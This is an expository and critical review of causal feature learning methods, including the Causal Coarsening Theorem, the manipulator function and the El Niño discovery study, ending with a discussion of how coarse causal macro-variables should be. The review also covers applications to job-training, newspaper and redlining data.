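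The corrected proof varies only the probabilities of the hidden states, which is not enough to break the tie in the bar example. A vertical bar appears exactly when H = 1, so anyone who sees one knows H, and the tie would stay at 0.5 even if the coin were unfair. Changing the weights does break the tie, so exceptions are still rare once all the probabilities can vary.

Chalupka acknowledges that his notion of coincidence is not purely mathematical. Under the usual measure, two images are as unlikely to have exactly the same effect as the weights are to satisfy a = b. He distinguishes the two cases by assuming that causal macro-variables exist in nature. Images that share a macro-level feature then have equal effects for a reason, while a = b remains a coincidence. The assumption is sensible for someone already looking for macro-variables, but it means that the theorem can't serve as evidence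 that a system has any.

### Near-ties

With finite data, the method can fail even without an exact tie. If the horizontal bar has weight 0.40 and H has weight 0.42, the observed probabilities are 0.50 for a single horizontal bar and 0.52 for a single vertical bar, so the theorem's conclusion holds. But with 1,000 images of each kind, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.022, which is larger than the true difference of 0.02. The difference reaches two standard errors only with about 5,000 images of each kind. The effects of setting the two images, however, are far apart, at 0.71 and 0.31.

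Exact ties between the two weights lie on a line, which has no area, but near-ties fill a strip around it. Two weights drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.45 would be within 0.02 of each other about 9% of the time. A system with 20 observational cells has 190 pairs, so there are many more chances for two cells to be hard to tell apart. Methods that rely on faithfulness have the same weakness, because an effect that confounding almost cancels looks like no effect in a small sample.

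It is safer to start with too many observational cells than too few. If a researcher divides the cells too finely, she runs a few unnecessary experiments and then merges the cells whose images turn out to have the same effect. But a cell that is too coarse may contain images with different effects, and testing a single image from it would not reveal this.

She can also test several images from each cell. Suppose half the images in a cell have only a vertical bar and half have only a horizontal bar. Ten randomly chosen images would all be the same kind only once in 512 tries. But if one kind made up 1% of the cell, she would miss it about 90% of the time with ten images.

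### One experiment per cell

The theorem leads to a simple procedure:

1. Estimate the observational partition from records. (The estimation needs its own learning algorithm.)
2. Pick one image from each observational cell, set it repeatedly and estimate P(T | man(i)).
3. Merge the observational cells whose images had the same effect.
4. Label every recorded image with the effect of its cell, and train a neural network to predict these labels from the pixels, so that it can also classify new images.

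The original example, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, has four observational cells. Four experiments give the probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, so the researcher merges the cells into two. If the images are black and white and 10 by 10 pixels, these four experiments determine the effects of more than 10³⁰ possible images.

Each experiment takes many trials, because the researcher has to estimate a probability. For a neuron, Chalupka and colleagues suggest showing the same image many times and counting how often the neuron's firing rate exceeds a threshold. About 30 presentations of each image would easily distinguish a probability of 0.25 from one of 0.75. The hidden variable H also has to vary during the experiment as it normally does. If the researcher tested every image in a laboratory where H is always 0, she would measure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. In this example, she would still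 find the right two cells, but the probabilities would be wrong.

If the output is a whole recording, Chalupka and colleagues also merge the observational cells of recordings, again by comparing one member of each cell.

The number of experiments grows with the number of observational cells, not the number of images. The method therefore saves many experiments when many images share the same observed probability, and none when every image has a different one.

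Some experiments are always necessary, because different mechanisms can produce the same records. The observed values 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 fit the original story, in which the horizontal bar is the cause and H adds the vertical bar. They fit equally well if the vertical bar is the cause, with a weight of 0.3, and a hidden coin that adds the horizontal bar also raises the probability of T by 0.5. Setting the image would then give 0.35 without a vertical bar and 0.65 with one. Both bars could also be causes with no confounding, so that setting an image has the same result as seeing it. The theorem limits the candidates to the 15 ways of merging or keeping four cells, and experiments are needed to choose among them. Chalupka lists learning without experiments as an open problem in his thesis.

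### The manipulator function

Once a researcher knows the cause, she may want to find the smallest change to an image that would alter its effect. Chalupka and colleagues define a manipulator function that takes an image i and a desired causal value k, and returns the image closest to i among images with C = k. To add a horizontal bar, for example, an ideal manipulator would blacken one row and leave every other pixel unchanged.

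Keeping the change small is meant to satisfy the 2015 paper's requirement that an intervention on C leave the spurious correlate unchanged. Adding a horizontal bar, for example, should neither add nor remove a vertical one. The manipulator doesn't check whether this holds. It searches for the closest image as a heuristic for leaving everything else unchanged, and how well this works depends on how distance is measured. The researchers used Euclidean distance, comparing images pixel by pixel, so shifting a drawing slightly to one side can count as a large change even if a person would hardly notice it.

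A computer can't go through every image, so the researchers use the neural network from the last step of the procedure. Their algorithm searches for an image that minimizes a weighted sum of its distance from the original image and the gap between the network's prediction and the desired effect. This search often finds images for which the network's prediction is wrong. Adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong answer, result from the same weakness.

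The researchers therefore test the altered images. In each round, the algorithm alters a batch of images, an experiment measures their real effects, and the network trains again with these results added to its data. If changing C with the manipulator function reliably changes the behaviour, that is strong evidence that C is the cause.

Chalupka and colleagues tried this on two problems. The first, called GRATING, uses the tree example from the 2015 paper, with at most one bar of each kind and random noise in about 3% of the pixels. They used the theorem to obtain causal labels for the images and trained a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units. In the first round, almost 40% of the altered images did not have the intended effect, but by round 20 this had fallen to about 6%. The average size of the changes stayed roughly constant, and the manipulator became better at preserving irrelevant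 pixels. It learned to add and remove horizontal bars while ignoring vertical bars, even though both were strongly correlated with the behaviour.

In the first round, the network often failed to change an image's effect, even though it already had causal labels for its training images. Each later round required new experiments, which were easy to run in GRATING because the simulation supplied the answers. The theorem therefore reduces the experiments needed to label the images in a dataset, but training a network to label unfamiliar images may require many more.

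The second problem uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and human judges from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The behaviour is a person's judgement that an image contains a particular digit, such as a 7. The researchers trained ten networks, one for each digit, on 5,000 images each. Each network then altered 1,000 images, either turning other digits into its own or making its own digit unrecognizable. Five people judged each altered image by typing a digit or a question mark, and the majority decided. Each round therefore used 50,000 judgements.

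The error fell over the rounds here too, but the changes became larger, because turning a 9 into a 0 means removing and adding whole strokes. In the researchers' pictures, the original digit gradually disappears from round to round as the new one takes shape.

The MNIST experiment tests the manipulator but not the Causal Coarsening Theorem. The researchers treat MNIST as already causal data because people labelled images that someone showed them, so there was no confounding to remove. The causes were also digits, which people already had names for. GRATING includes a confounder, but the researchers designed the problem themselves and already knew the cause. Neither problem shows whether the procedure can find an unknown cause in a real system with confounding.

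### Feedback and continuous data

In *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt lists three conditions for the theorem: the variables have finitely many values, there is no causal feedback, and the confounding meets a technical assumption. Feedback is common in biology. For example, an animal that moves its eyes in response to an image changes the next image that reaches its brain. An experimenter can avoid this by showing each image briefly and recording only the first response, but records of natural behaviour are made without these controls.

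The restriction to finitely many values is awkward in the social sciences, where outcomes such as income are close to continuous. The probability of any exact value of a continuous outcome is zero, so comparing such probabilities would put every input in the same cell. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, solve this by dividing the outcome Y into bins. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ share an observational cell if

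P(aₖ < Y ≤ aₖ₊₁ | x₁) = P(aₖ < Y ≤ aₖ₊₁ | x₂) for every bin.

The causal partition uses the same condition with do(x₁) and do(x₂). Huang and colleagues then prove the corrected theorem for these partitions, holding the causal and confounding partitions fixed as in Chalupka's thesis. In their informal summary, they wrongly describe observational cells as being "refined" into causal ones, but in their formal theorem the causal partition is correctly a coarsening of the observational one.

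The extension is useful but modest. The proof still assigns a probability to each exact input value, so a continuous input would need bins as well. The partition also depends on the choice of bins. If incomes from $10,000 to $20,000 formed one bin, a programme that raised everyone's income from $12,000 to $18,000 would appear to have no effect. Narrower bins would reveal the effect, but with fewer people in each, the probabilities would be harder to estimate.

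Huang and colleagues tested the effect of binning on data from the National Supported Work programme, a randomized trial of job training in the United States. They used age, education and whether participants had received the training to group them by predicted change in earnings. With ten bins and two groups, the result was almost the same as without bins. With four groups, binning removed a group that had appeared without bins, made up entirely of people who had received no training.

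The researchers then tried 13 settings, from 10 to 435 bins. The untrained group reappeared only with 218 and 435 bins. With 262 bins, at least 31% of the people in every group had received training. Huang and colleagues conclude that the algorithm, which is partly random, is more likely to recover the group with more bins. Two successes in 13 settings are weak support for that conclusion and give little guidance on how many bins to use.

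## The learning algorithms and their tests

A researcher has to find the observational cells before she can pick one image from each. She can't find them by counting outcomes, because in most datasets each image or weather map occurs only once, and one outcome is very little evidence about a probability. In 2016, Chalupka and colleagues published two algorithms that make up for this with information from similar cases. They tested one on their simulated neurons and the other on data from the Pacific Ocean.

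### The density method

Chalupka and colleagues based their first algorithm directly on the definitions of the fundamental cause and effect. It starts from pairs, each consisting of an image and the recording that followed it:

1. Estimate how probable each recording in the dataset would be after each image in the dataset.
2. Arrange the estimates in a matrix with one row per image and one column per recording.
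3. Cluster the rows to get groups of images with similar effects, and cluster the columns to get groups of recordings with similar causes.
4. Count how often each group of recordings follows each group of images, and merge groups with similar probabilities.
5. Train one classifier to sort new images into the final groups and another to sort new recordings.

For the simulated experiment, with its 10,000 images and 10,000 recordings, the matrix has 100 million entries. The researchers observed only 10,000 of these pairs, one for each image, so they had to estimate nearly every entry from other cases. A standard formula for this is

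P̂(j | man(i)) = Σₖ K(i, iₖ) K(j, jₖ) / Σₖ K(i, iₖ),

where K is large for two similar items and close to 0 for dissimilar ones. The estimate is high if images similar to i led to recordings similar to j.

Raw pixels and spike counts are a poor basis for judging similarity, so the researchers first compressed the data with autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The few numbers in that layer summarize the input.

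The method assumes that similar images have similar effects. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm works perfectly only if the probabilities change smoothly with both the image and the recording. This can't be true everywhere, because effects jump at the border between two cells. Whitening a single pixel of a horizontal bar, for example, removes the bar and lowers the probability of a pulse from 0.8 to 0. Huang and colleagues allow for such jumps in their version of the assumption. The simulated data made the problem easy, since each image was designed either to have a given bar or to lack it, with no partial bars.

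For step 3, the researchers used a clustering method that sets the number of groups automatically. They consider it safe to start with too many groups, because step 4 can merge the extra ones. Suppose the algorithm splits the recordings that contain only a pulse into two groups, according to whether the bottom neurons are firing in a rhythm, which they do half the time. Each group then has probability 0.4 after an image with only a horizontal bar, 0.08 after an image with both bars, and 0 after any other image. Because the two groups have identical probabilities, step 4 merges them, which restores the correct values of 0.8 and 0.16. Clustering the recordings by appearance would leave the two groups separate.

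If the groups differed in size, their columns would be proportional instead of identical, and rescaling each column to sum to 1 would make them match. The researchers compare groups using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Chalupka and colleagues merge any groups whose divergence is below a threshold. They add that so few groups are left at this stage that merging them by hand works best in practice.

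In the simulated run, the algorithm first produced more groups than necessary. For example, two of the image groups consisted of images with a vertical bar and had similar rows. After merging, four groups of images and four groups of recordings remained, and the estimated probabilities were very similar to the true ones. The researchers describe the final groups as pure, but that can only be approximately right, because one of the early groups of recordings combined the rhythm alone with some cases of rhythm and pulse together, and merging cannot separate recordings that are already mixed.

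In this run, the algorithm ignored a prominent but irrelevant rhythm and recovered variables that nobody had labelled for it. But the test was favourable. The researchers set every image themselves, so there was no confounding, and all four kinds of image were equally common. They also knew that the right number of groups was four, which someone merging groups by hand in a real experiment would not know.

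### The regression method

Estimating a density becomes much harder as the number of measurements grows. For the Pacific data, Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate Data*, replaced it with an easier problem, predicting the output from the input. With x for an input and y for an output, the algorithm has four steps:

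1. Train a neural network f to predict y from x by minimizing the total squared error, Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².
2. Cluster the predictions f(xᵢ). Each group of inputs becomes one state of the input macro-variable.
3. For each output y and each input state w, measure the distance from y to its k-th nearest neighbour among the outputs that occurred with w.
4. Cluster the outputs by these distances. Each group becomes one state of the output macro-variable.

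A network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average output for each input. Suppose a neuron produces 0 spikes after half the presentations of an image and 10 spikes after the rest. A prediction of g spikes has an average squared error of (g² + (10 − g)²)/2, which is smallest at g = 5.

The method also loses information here. If a second image always makes the neuron fire exactly 5 times, the best prediction for it is also 5, so the algorithm groups the two images together, even though their effects are very different and they never produce the same recording. The resulting cell is too coarse, which is the more dangerous error for anyone who then plans to test a single image from each cell.

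Chalupka and colleagues argue that such cases are a smaller risk in practice than a failed density estimate. This is plausible for a temperature map with hundreds of grid points, because two different distributions would need the same average at every point to be confused. It is less convincing if an input changes the variability of the output but not its average, since that alone would make the averages match everywhere. The researchers suggest training a network to predict a mixture of bell curves for each input instead of an average. A simpler remedy is to predict the square of the spike count as well. Its average is 50 for the first image and 25 for the second, so the two images would get different predictions. If the output only records whether something happened, predicting the average loses no information, because the average of a yes-or-no variable is its probability.

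Steps 3 and 4 also avoid density estimation, using the distance from an outcome to its k-th nearest neighbour instead. A short distance indicates a high probability, because common outcomes lie close together. For example, a temperature map is typical of westerly winds if it has close neighbours among the maps that occurred with westerly winds but not among those that occurred with easterly winds. The density method described each recording by one number per image in the dataset, whereas the regression method needs only four numbers per output when there are four input states.

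The distance to the k-th neighbour is not very sensitive to density when the data vary in many independent ways. In d dimensions, the distance is roughly inversely proportional to the d-th root of the density, so doubling the density halves the distance in one dimension but shortens it by only about 7% in ten. Nearby points in the ocean have similar temperatures, so the maps vary in far fewer independent ways than they have grid points, but small differences in probability would still be hard to detect.

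The researchers illustrate the difference from ordinary clustering with an artificial dataset in which x and y are independent and each falls into one of two separate intervals. A plot of the data has four separate squares, so a clustering algorithm should find four groups. The regression method finds only one state of x, because every value of x gives the same prediction about y. It also finds only one state of y.

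### Finding El Niño

Easterly winds normally push water west across the Pacific, and cold, deep water rises off South America to replace it. During El Niño, these winds weaken, less cold water rises, and the eastern Pacific warms. La Niña is the opposite phase, in which more cold water rises and the eastern Pacific cools. The United States National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) defines both by the temperature in Niño 3.4, a rectangle on the equator from 170°W to 120°W. El Niño is a three-month average more than 0.5°C above normal, and La Niña is one more than 0.5°C below it. A difference of more than 1.5°C counts as strong.

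Chalupka and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could find these states without being given the definition. They used daily data from 1979 to 2014 on sea temperatures and the west-to-east wind near the surface, in a band of the Pacific within 10 degrees of the equator. The data came from a reanalysis, which fits a climate model to the available observations and uses it to fill in times and places that nobody measured. Running weekly averages gave 13,140 pairs of wind and temperature maps, with each map a grid of 9 by 55 points.

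The number of pairs overstates the amount of evidence. Each week shares six of its seven days with the next, and El Niño returns every three to seven years, so 36 years contain between five and twelve cycles.

The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to predict each temperature map from the wind map for the same week. They then asked for four wind states and four temperature states. The algorithm returned the states without names, and the researchers named them after looking at how the average map in each group differed from the overall average. The table gives the estimated probability of each temperature state for each wind state, with "warm" and "cold" referring to the waters off the American coast:

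| Unusual wind | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly along the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Westerly along the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| Easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The state they called El Niño occurred only with unusually westerly winds along the equator, which climate scientists often associate with its causes.

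To justify the names, the researchers checked each state against the Niño 3.4 temperatures. They calculated the share of each state's maps that were beyond a given threshold, and defined the precision of the set of states as the largest of these shares. For El Niño, the precision was about 0.75 at the mild threshold of 0.5°C and 0.25 at the strong threshold of 1.5°C. For La Niña, it was about 0.85 and 0.5. The researchers also write that more than half of the maps in each of the two states were beyond the strong threshold, which conflicts with the 0.25 for El Niño. The 0.25 is more likely to be correct because they list it separately.

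These numbers support the names, but they don't include the share of all El Niño weeks that fell in the El Niño state. A state that contained only a tenth of those weeks could still have a precision of 0.75. The check also uses weekly temperatures, while NOAA uses three-month averages, so it counts short warm spells that NOAA would ignore.

To see how the states differ, Chalupka and colleagues matched each La Niña map with the most similar El Niño map and averaged the differences, then did the same for the other pairs of states. Changing the cold state to El Niño required adding a tongue of warm water that stretches west into the Niño 3.4 region, but changing it to the warm state did not. The algorithm had therefore distinguished El Niño from general warmth near the coast.

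The warm and cold coastal states may largely reflect the time of year. Winds and sea temperatures both change with the seasons, and the researchers' description of how they prepared the maps does not mention removing the seasonal cycle. If so, the season is a confounder for much of the table.

### Checking the El Niño result

The choice of four states was arbitrary, as the researchers acknowledge, so they repeated the analysis with every number from 2 to 16. Two or three states were too few to pick out El Niño and La Niña. Above four, the precision stayed high and rose slowly. Part of that rise is automatic, because smaller groups are easier to keep pure, and if every map had its own state, the precision would be 1. The groups were also nested, which is more informative. With each increase, the group that best matched El Niño was a subset of the previous one, so the algorithm was subdividing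 the same phenomenon instead of finding a new one. The researchers connect this to an open debate among climate scientists about whether there are several types of El Niño.

They also ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, on the temperature maps without the winds. With up to 16 groups, it never exceeded CFL's precision, which was already high with four states. Clustering wind and temperature maps jointly did not find El Niño either. The researchers conclude that other patterns in the temperature maps are more conspicuous than El Niño, which stands out only through its relation to the winds. If the seasons are among those patterns, subtracting the average map for each week of the year before clustering would make the comparison stronger.

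For another control, the researchers shuffled the maps in time so that winds and temperatures no longer belonged together. The method still returned four wind states when asked for four, but they all predicted the same temperatures. The probability of the first temperature state, for example, ranged only from 0.075 to 0.084. By CFL's definition, these four wind states are a single state, and it is up to the analyst to notice this and merge them. None of the temperature groups in the shuffled data contained a significant proportion of El Niño or La Niña maps, whatever number of states the researchers asked for. (The fact that the algorithm still found several temperature states raises a separate question about how CFL defines effects.)

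The control shows that the algorithm did not find El Niño from the temperature maps alone. But shuffling individual weeks destroys every connection between winds and temperatures, including any due to the seasons. Shifting the wind record by several whole years would be a stricter test, because it would keep the seasonal connection and break only the link between particular winds and the temperatures that accompanied them.

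### Winds and temperatures influence each other

The El Niño study supports the claim that CFL can find a scientifically important variable in real measurements. It does not establish what causes El Niño. Chalupka and colleagues note that their data were observational and that it isn't clear in advance whether treating the winds as the cause is reasonable. Winds change sea temperatures, but sea temperatures also change air pressure, which changes the winds.

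If warm water in the eastern Pacific weakened the easterly winds and the winds had no effect on the water, the El Niño state would still occur only with westerly winds, so the table could look the same. We can't use the order of events to tell cause from effect either, because each pair of maps covers the same week. The researchers matched winds with temperatures from the same week after consulting climate experts, and they left other delays for future work.

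The table therefore doesn't show how likely El Niño would be if something forced the winds to turn westerly. Researchers also can't assume that merging some of the wind states would be enough to make them causal, because the Causal Coarsening Theorem does not cover feedback.

Recalling the case of total cholesterol, the researchers claim too much when they write that two wind maps in the same cell are "guaranteed to have the same effect" on the temperature variable. That guarantee would require a system without feedback and an exact observational partition, but the Pacific has feedback, and the algorithm grouped the winds by average temperatures only.

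The researchers propose running a detailed climate model, switching its winds from one state to another, and checking whether El Niño becomes more likely. This experiment could in principle settle the question because, unlike the 36 years of records, it would test causation. The result would depend on how well the model reproduces the real ocean.

### The cfl package and brain lesions

The first tests needed custom code. Eberhardt and the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs later worked with software developers at the Schmidt Academy to turn CFL into cfl, an open-source Python package for researchers in any field. The academy's project page suggests searching neural data for variables such as personality and relating them to questionnaire answers.

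*What is Causal Feature Learning?*, a page of the CFL package's documentation, describes how the software estimates the conditional probabilities P(Y | X), then clusters the causes and the effects into states according to that estimate. Once trained, it can also assign new data to these states. The documentation describes members of a state as having the same effect, but if the data are observational, they share only the same prediction of Y. The software cannot determine from the data alone whether someone set the inputs or only observed them.

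Brain lesions seem well suited to such a tool because a scan records which of the brain's many small regions (voxels) a stroke has damaged, and doctors measure what the patient can no longer do. But nobody assigns strokes at random, and the damage follows a few typical patterns. *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology* reports that a few dozen numbers can describe the damage across more than 900,000 voxels almost completely.

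Suppose two neighbouring brain regions depend on the same artery, and only one of them matters for speech. If strokes always damage both together, CFL could find a state called "both regions damaged" that predicts speech problems very well, but no algorithm could learn from these patients which region is responsible. Sperber (2020) argues more generally that no method can remove the bias from correlated damage if it ignores what causes the correlations, though he expects the bias to be minor. If the bias is minor, lesion data may still be useful for proposing variables, but an experimenter could not follow up in the usual way because she cannot deliberately damage one region of a patient's brain.

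### DeepCFL

In *Learning macro variables using Auto encoders*, Swaroop, Elmoznino and Sridhar criticize CFL because its variables are discrete and not interpretable. A CFL variable is a list of groups, so if the true cause were a continuous quantity, such as temperature, CFL could only divide it into steps, and the labels would not indicate the order of the steps.

Their alternative, DeepCFL, uses two autoencoders. One compresses the input x into a short summary x_h, the other compresses the output y into y_h, and a simple function f predicts one summary from the other. The training process minimizes

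L = −ELBO(x) − ELBO(y) + λ ‖f(x_h) − y_h‖² / var(y_h).

The ELBO is a standard score for autoencoders that is higher when the network can reconstruct the original data from its summaries. The last term is the error in predicting y_h. Dividing by the variance of y_h prevents the network from reducing that error just by shrinking all the summaries towards a single value. The function f might be a linear formula or a small neural network. Its simplicity is meant to make the relation between the variables easy to understand.

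Swaroop and colleagues tested DeepCFL on pairs of images of digits, where the right summary of each image is the digit it contains. They measured how well the method's summaries of different digits formed separate clusters, and compared the method with a baseline. As in the digit experiment for the manipulator function, people already had names for the variables.

DeepCFL's target also differs from the fundamental cause. CFL discards anything about the input that makes no difference to the output, while the ELBO terms favor summaries that keep whatever helps to reconstruct the data. In the simulated neurons, the rhythm of the bottom population makes up a large part of each recording, so a good reconstruction has to include it. The prediction term works against this, because no image predicts that rhythm. The user has to choose the weight λ, which determines whether reconstruction or prediction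 dominates. The formula also does not distinguish between seeing an input and setting it, so DeepCFL, like CFL, needs experiments to establish causation.

### Job training, newspapers and redlining

Huang and colleagues applied CFL to three social science datasets. One was the randomized trial of job training on which they also tested binning. When they asked CFL for two groups, one consisted mainly of younger people who had received training and the other mainly of older people who had not. Education made little difference to these groups, but it mattered more when they asked for three or four.

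The algorithm also placed many young people without training in the same group as young people with it, which suggested that training did little for the young. The researchers checked this with an ordinary regression that allowed the effect of training to differ between people above and below the average age. Its coefficients imply the following average changes in annual earnings:

| Age | Without training | With training |
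|---|---|---|
| Average or below | +$2,790 | +$2,381 |
| Above average | +$1,120 | +$3,600 |

Training made no detectable difference to the earnings of younger participants but raised those of older ones by about $2,480. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.01). This is the clearest result of the three, but the split by age came from clustering the same people on whom the regression then tested it, so the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence. With only three inputs (age, education and training), a researcher could have tried this regression without CFL.

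Huang and colleagues stress that the inference depends on randomization. Without it, young people who could earn more anyway might have tended to skip the training. Trained and untrained people could then have had similar earnings even though the training worked.

The second dataset came from a 2009 study by Gerber, Karlan and Bergan, in which people received a free subscription to the liberal *Washington Post*, the conservative *Washington Times* or neither. The outcome for 3,347 participants was an index of political views, with higher values meaning more conservative. Huang and colleagues grouped the participants by age, sex, voting history and similar characteristics. They then estimated the newspapers' effects using these groups instead of the original variables.

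They report that the *Post* made readers more liberal and the *Times* made them more conservative, whereas in the original study both papers moved readers slightly to the left. The estimates don't support the claim about the *Times*. Its estimated effect ranged from −0.002 to 0.011 depending on the number of groups, with a standard error of about 0.047, and was negative with six groups. The estimated effect of the *Post* was between −0.065 and −0.074. Neither estimate was statistically significant.

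The researchers wanted to show that a few groups can replace a long list of variables without distorting the estimated effects, but a randomized trial is a weak test of this. Random assignment makes the people who receive each newspaper similar on average, so the estimates should stay roughly the same even if the groups are meaningless.

The harder case is observational data, for which Huang and colleagues offer a proof. They assume that the original variables account for all confounding and conclude that the groups do as well. But their groups contain people with the same observed outcomes, and the proof treats these people as if they would also have the same outcomes with treatment and the same outcomes without it. An invented example shows the difference:

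| | Share treated | Recovery if untreated | Recovery if treated | Overall recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 75% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Town B | 25% | 30% | 70% | 40% |

Treatment raises recovery by 40 percentage points in each town. Because the overall recovery rates are equal, CFL would put the towns in one group if treatment were not among its inputs. If the towns have equal populations, 55% of the treated people in the group recover, compared with 25% of the untreated, so the effect appears to be only 30 points. Exactly equal rates are a coincidence, but an algorithm that sorts thousands of people into three or four groups also merges many whose rates are only close. Including treatment among the inputs, as in the job-training analysis, avoids this particular problem.

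The third dataset concerned redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in neighbourhoods considered risky. The researchers used a score based on the risk grades that the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, gave to American neighbourhoods. They counted a census tract as treated if its score rose between 2010 and 2020, which was true of 487 out of 11,348 tracts. They matched these with similar tracts whose scores had not risen.

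Poverty rose slightly more in the treated tracts, and their change in median house value was about $22,600 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. When the researchers ran CFL on the matched tracts, it did not separate treated from untreated ones. They say this is expected when a treatment has no significant effect, but it would also happen if CFL had missed a small, real effect.

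The definition of treatment is a more basic problem. The agency issued its grades in the 1930s, so a rising score cannot mean that a neighbourhood experienced more redlining after 2010. The score more likely rose because the Census Bureau redrew the boundaries of some tracts, which changed the mix of old grades inside them. Regrouping a variable's values, as CFL does, cannot fix a variable that does not measure what its name suggests.

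A 2025 paper by Burauel, Hong and colleagues uses causal representation learning, the broader field of learning causal variables from raw data, to study economic complexity. Caltech Library includes the paper in its list of Frederick Eberhardt's publications.

### Choices that remain with the analyst

CFL leaves fewer decisions to the scientist than a hypothesis-driven experiment does, but the remaining ones can change the result.

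The most visible setting is the number of groups, which k-means needs in advance. The cfl package also offers DBSCAN, which finds the number of groups by looking for dense regions, but the user must decide how close points must be to count as dense. The density method similarly needs a threshold for merging groups. The El Niño result held when the number of states changed from four to sixteen, which is reassuring. But in the job-training data, an analyst who stopped at two groups would have concluded that education hardly mattered.

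A less obvious choice is how to measure distance between predictions. Two wind maps belong together if the network predicts similar temperatures for them. Ordinary Euclidean distance counts every grid point equally, so regions where temperatures vary a lot dominate the grouping, whether or not they are important. The choice matters even with a single outcome such as earnings, because a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 is the same in dollars as a rise from $50,000 to $51,000 but is a 100% increase rather than 2%.

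The network also has to avoid both underfitting and overfitting. If it learns too little, it predicts the same output for every input, and all the inputs end up in one group. If it memorizes the training data, it predicts for each input the output that happened to occur with it. Clustering the predictions is then the same as clustering the outputs, which brings back the irrelevant patterns that CFL is supposed to ignore.

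The usual safeguard against overfitting, which Chalupka and colleagues used for the Pacific data, is to stop training when predictions for held-out data no longer improve. When weekly averages overlap, a randomly held-out week shares most of its days with weeks in the training data, so a network that had memorized those weeks would still predict it well. Holding out whole years would be safer.

Someone has to decide what to measure and where. Chalupka and colleagues note that they gave the algorithm no information about El Niño except by restricting the maps to the equatorial Pacific. That restriction helped considerably, because it excluded weather elsewhere that might otherwise have accounted for one of the four states. They also knew to pair temperatures with winds. A scientist studying a less familiar system would have to make both choices without knowing what she was looking for.

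## How coarse a causal variable should be

In theory, CFL's definitions fix the number of groups, because they allow only one correct partition of the inputs and one of the outputs. In practice, estimated probabilities are never exactly equal, so analysts choose the number, such as four wind states or six groups of newspaper readers. Exact equality may also be the wrong criterion for grouping.

### Nearly equal effects

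Chalupka and colleagues call the existence of macro-level causes an empirical question. But if images grouped under the same cause must have exactly equal effects, no experiment could confirm that such causes exist. With enough trials, a researcher can show that two images have different effects, or that any difference is smaller than some amount, but not that the effects are exactly equal.

Grouping states only when their effects are exactly equal can still produce many groups. In an example from Chalupka's thesis, two states of a gas belong together exactly when their average kinetic energy is the same, so the resulting variable is temperature, with infinitely many groups. Reducing these to a few requires merging states with different effects. Chalupka advises researchers to check beforehand, by plotting the data or from physical knowledge, whether a few discrete values could approximate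 the system well.

The obvious remedy is to require only that effects be nearly equal, and causal abstraction provides a way to state this. It compares a detailed causal model of a system with a simple one, using a function τ that converts each detailed state into a simple state. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention x on the detailed model,

τ(result of x) = result of the corresponding intervention on the simple model.

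If the models are probabilistic, the two results must have the same probabilities. CFL's partition of causes is a special case in which the simple model has one cause and one effect, and the condition is P(E | man(i)) = P(E | do(C(i))) for every image i.

In 2019, Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern relaxed this definition to allow the two results to differ by a limited amount. Huang and colleagues cite their work for a requirement that every micro-state x in a cell satisfy

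|P(y | x) − average of P(y | x′) over the cell| < ε for every outcome y.

Applied to effects, this separates good macro-variables from bad ones without requiring the effects grouped together to be exactly equal. If a vertical bar changed the probability of a pulse from 0.80 to 0.79, a single probability for "horizontal bar present" would be off by only 0.005. For medium total cholesterol, which covers heart-disease risks of 0.1 and 0.8, the error would be 0.35.

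Rischel and Weichwald require closeness only on average, which can hide a rare but serious error. Suppose doctors reach medium cholesterol by raising HDL in 99% of patients and LDL in 1%. Predicting the average risk of 0.107 for every patient gives an average error of only about 0.014, but the error for patients with raised LDL is 0.69.

When CFL merges images whose effects are only approximately equal, its answer is also no longer unique. Suppose three images produce a pulse with probabilities 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72, and the researcher merges images whose effects differ by less than 0.05. She can merge the first with the second, or the second with the third, but not all three. Both partitions satisfy her rule, and the data give no reason to prefer one over the other.

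Approximation is a bigger problem for the Causal Coarsening Theorem. In the earlier near-tie, two kinds of image had observed probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52 but effects of 0.71 and 0.31. With a tolerance of 0.03, the researcher would put them in one observational cell, and no later merging could separate them. An approximate version of the theorem would have to bound how often such mistakes occur, or how large they are. Huang and colleagues don't provide such a bound, and they state their approximate requirements for observed probabilities, not effects.

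### Regular partitions

Huang and colleagues also propose a weaker requirement from graph theory. They treat inputs and outputs as points, and join each input x to each output y with a line of weight P(y | x). A cell of inputs and a cell of outputs form a regular pair if the average weight between them changes by at most ε when it is computed over any part of each cell that contains more than a fraction ε of that cell. They claim that partitions in which nearly all pairs are regular always exist.

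The proof relies on a lemma that applies only if the average weight between any two large sets of points is within a fixed factor of the overall average. But no lines join inputs to other inputs, so the average weight between two large sets of inputs is 0, and the condition fails. The claim still holds, because Szemerédi's regularity lemma, a standard result, has a version for weights between 0 and 1 that doesn't need this condition.

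A more serious problem is that a regular partition guarantees little. In a cell of 1,000 images with ε = 0.1, the requirement covers only groups of more than 100 images, so 50 images could have completely different effects from the rest. A researcher who tests one image from the cell would probably not discover this.

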